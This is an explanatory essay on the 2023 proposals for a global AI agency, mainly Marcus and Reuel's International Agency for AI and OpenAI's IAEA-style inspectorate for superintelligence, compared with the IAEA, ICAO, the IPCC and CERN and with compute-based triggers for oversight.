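# The 2023 proposals for a global AI agency

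## What prompted the proposals, and the institutions they copied

Between April and November 2023, researchers, company executives, a former US secretary of state and serving officials published designs for an international body to govern advanced artificial intelligence. They variously proposed an inspectorate, a scientific panel, a shared laboratory, and a deal between the United States and China. Most modelled their designs on an existing international organisation, very often the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

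Any such body needs a mandate, which sets out its tasks and their limits. It also needs a trigger, the event or measured quantity that brings an AI system, a company or a country under its authority. The older institutions define their mandates and triggers in very different ways.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns to read and write from vast amounts of text. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free research preview to gather feedback. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025).

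A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it scored among the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous version had scored in the bottom 10%. Even someone who knew nothing about AI could see from that comparison that the technology was moving fast.

Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed within a week, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later passed 31,000, but no pause followed.

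The letter's longer-term demands are more relevant to the agency proposals. The signatories wanted new regulators dedicated to AI and someone to track highly capable systems and "large pools of computational capability". They did not say whether the regulators should be national or international, and they did not propose a global body. The first of the 2023 proposals for one followed in April.

Then, on 30 May, leading figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The nuclear comparison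 was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that AI researchers needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the atomic bomb.

It would be too neat to say that the statement caused the proposals, since OpenAI's own call for an international inspectorate came out about a week before it. The events came so close together that they are hard to separate. But the change in what respectable people would propose was real and quick. By July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, could cite seven earlier publications as examples of calls for global AI initiatives centred on international institutions. The main designs and endorsements, in order, were these:

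- April 2023: Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist, proposed a neutral, nonprofit International Agency for AI.
- May 2023: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an inspectorate for superintelligence projects. By superintelligence they meant future AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.
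- June 2023: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke in favour of the idea, and so did the British government, which went on to host a summit on AI safety in November.
- July 2023: Ho and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, described four possible institutions.
- August 2023: Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify national regulators.
- August 2023: Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed three bodies modelled on climate science, arms control and finance.
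- October 2023: Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, proposed arms control between the United States and China.
- October 2023: Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, a single international laboratory for advanced AI.
- October 2023: Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium to evaluate AI risks.

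### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA, founded in 1957, was the favourite model, though critics soon disputed the comparison. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. It owns almost none of the facilities and material it monitors, unlike the international authority that the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's authority over a country comes from agreements the country has signed. The most important treaty behind these agreements is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which now has 191 parties. A party that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promises never to acquire one and must place all its nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty and choose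 which peaceful facilities to offer for inspection.

A government first declares the type, quantity and location of its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose staff then verify the declaration. The government also sends accounting reports, gives notice of transfers, and provides the designs of its facilities. It must supply the first design information for a new plant as soon as it decides to build, long before any uranium arrives.

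Inspectors then compare a plant's own records with the government's reports and confirm that the material is physically there. In its brochure on safeguards, the IAEA compares this to auditing a bank. Inspectors count and weigh items, measure them with radiation detectors and send small samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, because traces of enriched uranium or plutonium can reveal undeclared work. In 2023 the agency carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, with 26,000 seals and 1,376 cameras in place, on a regular safeguards budget of €162 million.

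Every year the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws a conclusion about each state with a safeguards agreement, and how much it can conclude depends on its access. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, part of it hidden inside its declared nuclear programme, while inspectors verified what Iraq had chosen to show them. In 1997 the IAEA's board responded by approving a model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and obliges governments to report on related research and equipment. By June 2024 it was in force in 142 states. For those states the IAEA may conclude that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, while for states with only the older comprehensive agreement it can conclude this only about declared material.

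The IAEA uses a measure called the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material counts as a problem. Its glossary defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), it is the amount containing 25 kilograms of that isotope.

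The significant quantity is the kind of physical trigger sought in the AI proposals, but it determines what inspectors must be able to detect, and therefore how often they visit, rather than which countries come under safeguards. The IAEA combines it with an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts: seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspections must be frequent enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between two of them.

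The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium is also partly political. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would need to inspect about twice as often and would have to find the money for this despite being chronically short of funds.

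Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Statute reserves some seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the whole membership elects the rest by region. The Board decides most matters by simple majority, and no country has a veto. If it finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct the breach and must report the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off nuclear assistance and ask for equipment back. It cannot impose wider sanctions or use force. Those powers belong to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

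The IAEA's full enforcement procedure is rarely used. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2022), counted only six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022. Iran's case shows the procedure's power and its limits. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities. When Iran refused, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A nuclear deal suspended those sanctions in 2015, and they came back into force in 2025.

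On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again, because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined in. Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. The Board did not vote to report the case to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding (the Statute requires a report but sets no deadline). The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). Russia and China could not stop the resolution, but they can veto any Security Council action that might follow, so expectations are low.

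Before the strikes, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. Dividing that by the significant quantity of 25 kilograms gives a little over ten, which is the basis for the press's phrase "enough for ten nuclear weapons".

### The International Civil Aviation Organization

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states rather than inspecting airlines, though people often misunderstand this. Its 193 member states agree on safety standards, which they attach as annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of civil aviation. Each state then writes the standards into its own law, licenses its own pilots and airlines, and sends out its own inspectors.

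The audits began in January 1999 and were mandatory from the start. They were a response to what ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution* describes as widespread concerns about aviation oversight worldwide. By January 2025 ICAO had covered 187 states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic. Auditors work through a standard list of questions, such as whether the country has an aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft and records, whether the regulator has enough qualified staff, and whether it follows up on the faults it finds. A country's score is the share of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily.

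The average score was 68.67% in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024. Countries did worst at resolving safety problems they had identified (57.14%) and second worst at continuing surveillance of licence holders (63.07%).

ICAO calls the worst failures "significant safety concerns". The term applies when a government lets, for example, an airline keep flying without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO says the finding concerns the regulator and does not by itself mean that a particular airline is unsafe. It sends the technical details to every member state so that each can take whatever action it thinks necessary. ICAO has no power to ground airlines, but other governments can refuse them entry to their airspace, which gives the country a strong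 reason to fix its regulator.

### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Governments created the IPCC in 1988, through the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, to tell them what climate science had established. It does not regulate, carry out inspections or do its own research. Every few years, its member governments agree on the outline of a new assessment and nominate experts, and several hundred unpaid scientists read and summarise the published literature. Outside experts review the first draft, governments and experts review the second, and the authors have to answer every comment.

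In an unusual final step, government delegates meet to approve each large report's short Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus, with the scientists in the room. A delegation can object to a word, a number or the order of two sentences, but the scientists can refuse any change that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole and do not edit them in this way. The procedure is exhausting and tends to produce cautious prose, but a government that has approved every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss the science afterwards.

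The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works slowly. Its sixth round of assessment began in 2015, and governments approved the final synthesis in March 2023, the same week OpenAI released GPT-4. Under the panel's rules, its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it.

### CERN, and two bodies from finance

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model for people who want countries to build something together. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 because physics research required machines that none of them could afford alone. Member states pay in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The money pays for shared facilities, above all the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around. University teams from around the world build the detectors, run experiments there and take the data back to their own institutions.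 CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Membership is voluntary, and CERN has no authority over physics done anywhere else.

Two financial institutions appear less often in the proposals. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the banking crisis, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to spot and reduce risks to the world financial system. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publishes lists of the countries that fall short, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them.

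### Compute, and why it looked measurable

The IAEA can weigh plutonium. An AI agency with a comparable trigger for oversight would also need something to measure, and in 2023 the obvious candidate was compute, the computing power used to train or run a system.

The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (Chip makers quote FLOP per *second*, which is a speed. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, however long it takes.) For a language model there is a well-known rule of thumb:

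training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

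One can also calculate the computation used in a training run from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. A thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would need about 29 days for a run the size of GPT-3's. So an inspector who knew what chips a company had, and how long it had used them, could calculate the most computation it could have used for training without seeing the model. IAEA inspectors do something quite similar when they compare a nuclear plant's records with its stock.

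There was also evidence that training compute was a useful guide to performance. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. If performance rises that predictably with compute, a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which rules apply) is a reasonable stand-in for a capability threshold, and its great advantage is that regulators can apply it before the model exists.

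Training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, took thousands of specialised chips in large data centres whose electricity use was conspicuous, and only a few companies in the world could design or make those chips. Ho and colleagues note that American, Japanese and Dutch export controls were already keeping certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China, and they suggest that controlling such inputs might make an international agreement easier to monitor.

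Although training compute can be measured, OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, so the pause letter's threshold of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" could not be tied to a published number. The first prominent official number came on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

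A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1957. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips, which let more people afford a run of a given size but don't change how many FLOP it uses. The rest came from better algorithms, which reduce the FLOP needed. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in one year might therefore need a good deal less a few years later, and fall below a threshold that would once have covered it.

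## Marcus and Reuel's neutral, nonprofit International Agency for AI

On 18 April 2023, Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called for the immediate creation of a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI" in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, a guest article for The Economist. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought, and was a well-known critic of large language models. Reuel was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. They wanted governments, large technology companies, nonprofits, universities and the public to back the agency, which would look for policies and technical tools to keep AI safe. Their design was the first of the 2023 proposals, and it had no compute threshold or other trigger.

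Marcus and Reuel were mostly worried about chatbots already on the market. ChatGPT had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. After an op-ed tried to explain the mistake, Microsoft's Bing Chat made a similar one and attributed it to USA Today, whose information it had got backwards. Governments were each responding differently. They had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in a year, Italy had banned ChatGPT, and Britain planned to split oversight among several agencies. Marcus and Reuel argued that this patchwork left loopholes, and that companies should not want to build a separate model for every jurisdiction. This second point is the closest they come to explaining why a company would cooperate.

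Marcus and Reuel also cited a poll in which 91% of 13,000 people across 11 countries agreed that AI needs careful management. This is weak support for an agency, since someone can want AI managed carefully without wanting an international body to do it.

### Three jobs for the agency

Marcus and Reuel explained the agency's work mainly through examples, starting with hiring. An employer can paste a job candidate's whole file into ChatGPT and ask for a judgment. Marcus and Reuel called this an "off-label" use, like a doctor prescribing a drug for a purpose that no regulator approved. People had found some ways to measure bias in older, more interpretable systems, but nobody could ensure that ChatGPT's answer would be unbiased. The agency would help decide how to handle such uses and would develop tools for auditing them.

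The article describes no auditing method. One obvious method is to submit pairs of files that differ only in the candidate's sex and compare the answers. This is easy for one fixed question, but employers will word their questions in thousands of ways, and the company may change the model next month, so finding no bias with one wording is rather weak evidence about another. An auditor would need automated tests and continuing access to the model. Policy and tools seem to belong together here, because a government can hardly enforce a ban on biased answers if it cannot find them.

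The agency would also measure how much misinformation there is, how fast it is growing, and how much AI contributes. AI's contribution would be hard to measure even if investigators could identify every false post on a social network and tell which ones a chatbot wrote. The chatbot's share would overstate AI's contribution if people would have written many of the same falsehoods anyway, and understate it if AI had helped people spread the rest. So the agency would need both a good detector and an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Marcus and Reuel concede that existing technology is better at generating misinformation than at detecting it.

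Their last example, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, was only weeks old. In these programs, a language model splits a goal into tasks and hands them to other AI systems, which let amateurs build systems that were difficult to debug or even understand. The article quotes Marek Rosa, the head of an AI company, who expected billions of AI agents to run on servers and wanted something like antivirus software to guard against them. For problems like this, the agency would have experts on call to give governments and companies quick advice.

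### An agency without a trigger

Marcus and Reuel don't specify what amount of compute, number of users or type of product would give the agency authority over a company. They also leave out membership, voting, the budget and penalties. A short magazine article has little room for such details, and they say that finding the right model will take time. Still, the two precedents they offer lead to very different agencies. The IAEA has a right to inspect, while under ICAO, which they call a softer model, countries make their own laws but take advice from a global body.

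An agency built like the IAEA would send inspectors into an AI company's data centre, whereas one built like ICAO would check whether the country's regulator was competent. The proposed mandate, to promote "safe, secure and peaceful" AI, repeats the article's wording for the IAEA's purpose. But the example tasks are advice, tools and meetings of experts, which are closer to ICAO's work. The proposed agency would still be somewhat weaker than ICAO, whose audits are mandatory and can lead other governments to close their airspace to a country's airlines if the result is bad. Reuel later co-wrote Trager and colleagues' more definite plan of August 2023, which follows the ICAO approach by certifying national regulators.

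The agency's broad mandate is a separate difficulty. Biased hiring falls under employment law, misinformation under media law, and runaway agents under software security, and few regulators handle all three. By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that the search for a single global institution had faded, because the problems and organisations involved were too varied, and geopolitics too complicated, for one body to manage. Many expected several overlapping institutions instead.

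### The case for joining research to governance

Unlike a plain call for regulation, Marcus and Reuel's proposal would have the agency do research. A good misinformation detector would benefit many people who never paid for it, so a company might not find it profitable to build. They conclude that such work needs independent support and that the agency should provide it.

Marcus had made a similar argument in 2017, when he proposed in The New York Times a CERN for AI, with medicine in mind. In October 2023 he wrote that the argument still held, because some problems were too complex for a single laboratory and not lucrative enough for companies such as Google and Meta. Every large technology company was by then making some effort on safety, but he thought the combined results were poor. Nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to the facts or resist jailbreaks, which are prompts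 that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

Of these examples, the case for public or charitable money is strongest for measuring how much misinformation AI products add to the world. AI companies have a commercial reason to work on accuracy, because businesses will pay more for a chatbot that invents fewer facts, but they have much less reason to measure that misinformation.

The body that pays for the research need not also govern. CERN does research without regulating physics, and the IPCC neither does research nor regulates. One argument for combining the two roles is that people who build a test know where it fails and can tell the rule-writers what nobody can yet check. But an agency with its own detector would have a stake in defending it. It would also have to publish freely as a laboratory while keeping companies' secrets as an auditor. Marcus and Reuel do not discuss these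 problems, though firmly separating research from governance within the agency might solve most of them.

### Rumman Chowdhury's call for global oversight

Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center who works on responsible AI, called for a global body in Wired that same month. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2023), she wanted it to deal with the social, economic and political disruption from generative AI. She argued that no individual government, academic group or civil society group could do this, and that companies were not "willing or able" to do it.

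Marcus and Reuel worried mainly that rules were inconsistent and tools were missing. Chowdhury argues that every existing institution is weak and that companies are also unwilling. Marcus and Reuel say no solution will succeed unless companies are on board, which may be impossible if Chowdhury is right about them.

In June, Chowdhury and Sue Hendrickson wrote in The Hill that a global body's mission should be "optimizing human flourishing". In the passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, they contrast this with making billions more for the people who build AI. This mandate is even broader than Marcus and Reuel's, and it is hard to imagine what would trigger it. Chowdhury later co-authored the July paper by Ho and colleagues, which divides the work among four possible institutions.

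### From the TED stage to the Senate

Marcus (2023) called for a global nonprofit to regulate AI in *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, a talk he gave at the TED conference in April 2023. It has had about 1.5 million views on TED's website. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had spoken earlier, and MediaPost, reporting from the conference, described Brockman's talk as a new version of "move fast and break things". By the end of May, Brockman had put his name to a separate international proposal.

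The idea reached the US Senate on 16 May, when Marcus testified beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Two models of AI oversight*, Marcus recalls that Altman told him before the hearing that he supported an international agency. Surprised, Marcus suggested that he tell the senators, and Altman did. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, both men asked for an international body, a new American regulator, and licences for companies operating models above a certain risk level. Marcus wanted the American regulator to review models before and after release, and to be able to recall them.

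A level of risk goes some way toward defining when oversight should apply, but it is much harder to measure than compute. In June Marcus made a more definite proposal that governments should approve any AI system before large-scale deployment, and that its developer should have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. This would cover a fairly small model with 100 million users, which a compute threshold might miss, but not a very dangerous model that a company kept for its own use. For the harms Marcus talked about most, such as misinformation, defamation and bias, the number of users is probably a better guide than the size of the training run.

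These powers were for national governments. Marcus recommended an agency in each country as well as an international one in *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, his slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund that month. He thought a voluntary international agency would be a good start, but "maybe not enough in long run".

### The Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI

In early May, Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he had spent all his time since TED gathering collaborators and talking to leaders in government, business and science, and he appealed to philanthropists for help. In July, at a summit in Geneva, he announced the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI, which he had founded with Reuel and Karen Bakker, a professor at the University of British Columbia. Its first philanthropic partner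 was Omidyar Network.

The centre was more modest than the agency. It would produce what Marcus, in *Jumpstarting AI Governance*, called "governance-in-a-box", a package of tools, training, consulting and best practice for regulating AI. Countries that lacked the expertise to write their own rules would get it at minimal cost and adapt it to their needs. Marcus argued that a small group with charitable money could move faster than governments. He also argued that if many countries adopted the same procedures, the big companies would have to take them seriously, since no company wants to train a separate model for each of 193 countries.

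This plan needed no treaty and no company's permission, but it had no authority, because any country could ignore the package. For some purposes, it was also aimed at the wrong countries. A common rulebook might well help thirty small states bargain with OpenAI over a chatbot sold to their citizens. But the most powerful models came from companies in the United States and China, which already had plenty of expertise, and the package gave neither country a new reason to restrain those companies.

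Bakker fell ill in June and died on 14 August 2023. Marcus wrote in *Karen Bakker, 1971-2023* that she had worked on the project until almost her final days. Just over a year later, *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, by David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb (2024), listed the centre among projects "already in development". Although Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network, the centre's first backer, he and Harris were asking philanthropists to fund a new body. They wanted a gift in the tens of millions of dollars to pay for 50 to 60 experts for three years, after which the United Nations could take over the institution. Among other work, the experts would help governments write compatible laws and would prototype a global licensing standard.

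In 2026 the World Economic Forum's profile of Gary Marcus still named him as the centre's chief executive, but it is unclear whether the centre still does any work. Nobody has set up the International Agency for AI.

Reuel's best-known later contribution to the subject is the plan written with Trager and colleagues. Marcus has kept campaigning, directing much of his effort at the companies and at American regulation. In his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, he argues that AI companies expect citizens to bear the costs of their products, according to Hendrix's *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024). In a May 2026 commentary in Fortune, Marcus and two co-authors complained that the United States had about 1,200 AI bills but no sound way to judge them.

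Marcus has also become more critical of AI agents. In 2023 he and Reuel wanted experts to give guidance on AutoGPT, which they said "may or may not prove to be safe". In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), published on 10 October 2026 after news of incidents involving Anthropic's agents, he compared such agents to cars with defective brakes. The advisory agency proposed in the Economist article could have recommended a recall but not ordered one.

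### Could companies capture it?

Regulators sometimes end up serving the firms they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. An agency that cannot work without company support seems especially vulnerable to this. It would need companies to show it their models, and Marcus complained that outside scientists could not find out what data GPT-4 was trained on. A company that dislikes a rule can also threaten to leave. Harris and Deb give the example of Altman, who in 2023 threatened to withdraw OpenAI's products from Europe over a disclosure requirement in the EU's draft AI law. He backed down after a European commissioner challenged the threat. But the EU could bargain with access to a market of several hundred million people, and a voluntary agency would have no comparable leverage.

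By June 2023, Marcus was warning of rules that entrenched the largest companies while doing too little for everyone else. He disliked seeing politicians photographed with technology executives when few scientists were present. He wanted to give independent scientists and civil society a real place in the negotiations, and then to seek charitable funding. Philanthropy reduces dependence on AI companies but creates dependence on donors. Harris and Deb acknowledge this and call for checks on funders' power. They also report that the Gates Foundation was the World Health Organization's second-largest donor in 2018–19, giving $531 million, compared with $893 million from the United States government. A private foundation that gives that much can affect which diseases get attention even if it never asks for anything improper.

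On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. The commentator Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public body to receive reports or impose penalties. Marcus said that day that self-regulation was not enough, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). The commitment is national and was never meant to be an international agency, but it shows that companies can give their backing, one of the few things the 2023 article required, on easy terms when no public authority enforces it.

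Capture by the companies is not inevitable, and an agency could start with their support and acquire legal powers later. Marcus's remark to the IMF suggests he had something like this in mind. However, the companies would help design the agency during its voluntary years, when they could most easily withdraw.

### Neutral between whom?

The word "neutral" leaves open the hardest political choices, which existing institutions settle through voting rules. Under CERN's rule of one vote per member state, countries with no AI industry could outvote the United States and China on how to govern American and Chinese companies. Reserved seats for the most advanced countries, as on the IAEA's board, would give the United States and China a permanent say in judging themselves. Either arrangement might be defensible, but the countries it disadvantaged would be unlikely to call it neutral. Marcus and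 Reuel do not choose between them, and their article does not mention China.

Measuring misinformation would make it harder for the agency to stay neutral, because it would have to decide which statements are false. When ICAO's auditors ask whether a country has enough qualified aviation inspectors, its politics hardly affect the answer. Marcus and Reuel also wanted the agency to consider penalties for spreading misinformation on a large scale. Governments that censor their critics would welcome an international definition of misinformation that they could cite. Harris and Deb think democracies should not copy China's overall approach, given its record of surveillance and censorship, but they see its rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) as possible common ground. Deepfakes seem a better place for a neutral agency to begin, since whether a video is synthetic is a technical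 question, while whether a political claim is misleading often isn't.

Marcus also expected disagreement within the field. In the bleak future he described to the IMF, nothing happens in 2023 because people working on "AI safety" and "AI ethics" cannot agree on what the problem is. Safety researchers tended to worry about losing control of future systems, while ethicists tended to worry about discrimination and other present harms. An agency would have to divide its budget between the two groups, and whoever decided the split would be taking a side.

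Kissinger and Allison later rejected Marcus's idea, arguing that leading states would have to give up some sovereignty. An agency that only gave advice and did research would avoid most of that objection, but it would depend on those states to act on its findings.

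## OpenAI's proposal for an inspectorate of superintelligence projects

On 22 May 2023, six days after testifying beside Marcus in the Senate, Sam Altman published his own proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*, with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. It is about 800 words long, and people mostly remember it for the claim that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence projects.

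Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They worried much less about the chatbots of 2023. OpenAI's leaders wanted an agency eventually, for systems that nobody had built yet, whereas Marcus and Reuel had wanted one immediately because of harms that were already happening.

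### The trigger and the powers

The agency would have authority over "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". OpenAI gave no number for either measure. It also didn't say which should count when the two disagree, as they will whenever better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. "Effort" could cover a company, a university laboratory or a secret government programme, but OpenAI didn't say whether it meant to include secret government programmes.

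Capability is closer than compute to what makes a model dangerous, but nobody can measure it until the model is at least partly trained, whereas compute can be measured earlier. The most workable reading seems to be that the agency would use compute to decide which projects to inspect and capability to decide what to do next, though "Governance of superintelligence" has only a sentence or two on the matter.

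Once a project crossed the threshold, the agency could inspect its systems, require audits, test whether it met safety standards, restrict how widely it deployed a system and set the level of security. The first three powers resemble what the IAEA does at nuclear plants. The other two go further, since IAEA inspectors can check where a country's uranium is but cannot tell the country to run fewer reactors. An agency that controlled "degrees of deployment" might let a company use a model internally but not sell it, or sell access through its own servers but not publish the weights, the learned parameters that let anyone with enough chips run the model. Security matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model too.

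The proposal's list of powers does not include stopping a training run, though it ends in "etc." This omission matters because OpenAI expected these systems to be more powerful than any existing technology, and such a system could do harm inside the laboratory before anyone deployed it. OpenAI also did not specify who would write the safety standards, which countries would have votes, who would pay, or what would happen to a company that refused an inspection. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* repeated TechCrunch's view that such a body might be unable to shut down an offending company but could at least monitor it.

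### Existential risk only

OpenAI's leaders wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and to leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. This largely avoids the neutrality problem in Marcus and Reuel's design. The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to agree on what a chatbot should tell people about Chinese politics, but neither wants humanity to die out. This narrow focus also means the agency could do nothing for the law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of harassment.

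The boundary is also less clear than it looks. A model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen could cause a local outbreak or a global catastrophe, and an inspector could hardly know in advance which. "Governance of superintelligence" blurs the line further by saying that people around the world should decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems. What an AI may say is presumably one of those bounds, so the proposal seems to assign the same question to both individual countries and the whole world. OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to design the democratic process.

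"Governance of superintelligence" proposed letting companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. It described the risks of existing systems as in line with those of other internet technologies. Every product OpenAI was selling at the time, including GPT-4, would therefore have been exempt.

If projects below a capability threshold are exempt, the agency cannot tell that a project has crossed the threshold unless someone was already measuring it. Most countries in the nuclear system have to declare all their nuclear material, long before they have enough for a bomb. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to report large chip clusters and training runs well below the level at which audits begin. OpenAI objected only to "burdensome mechanisms" for smaller models, so it would probably have accepted a short form about chips.

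### A joint project, or a speed limit

The inspectorate was the second of three ideas in the OpenAI text. The first was coordination between the leading projects, and OpenAI suggested two ways to achieve it. The third was technical research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which OpenAI called an open question.

"Governance of superintelligence" suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join. Companies in the same project would have no reason to cut corners to beat each other. But whoever ran the project would control the most powerful technology in the world, and the post did not discuss who that should be. Later that year, the MAGIC proposal centered on a single laboratory.

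Alternatively, the projects could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with the new agency backing the agreement. This is an appealing idea that is very hard to write down as a rule, because capability has no unit. A model that goes from 50% to 60% on an exam has not become 20% more capable in any useful sense. The nearest substitute is probably what researchers call effective compute:

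effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If the agreement allows effective compute to double each year, and better algorithms alone double efficiency each year, the compute used in the largest training run cannot grow. If efficiency triples, it has to shrink by a third. To measure efficiency, an inspector has to see how a company trains its models, which is among its most closely guarded secrets. Enforcing a growth cap would therefore require much more intrusive inspections than enforcing a compute threshold.

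A cap at the frontier would also hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could grow faster than the cap until they caught up. That may be good for everyone else, but it gives the leader a strong reason to refuse unless it gets something in return.

### From voluntary practice to an international authority

OpenAI's leaders saw the founding of the international agency as the last of three steps. First, companies could voluntarily begin doing some of what the agency might one day require. Then individual countries could put the requirements into effect.

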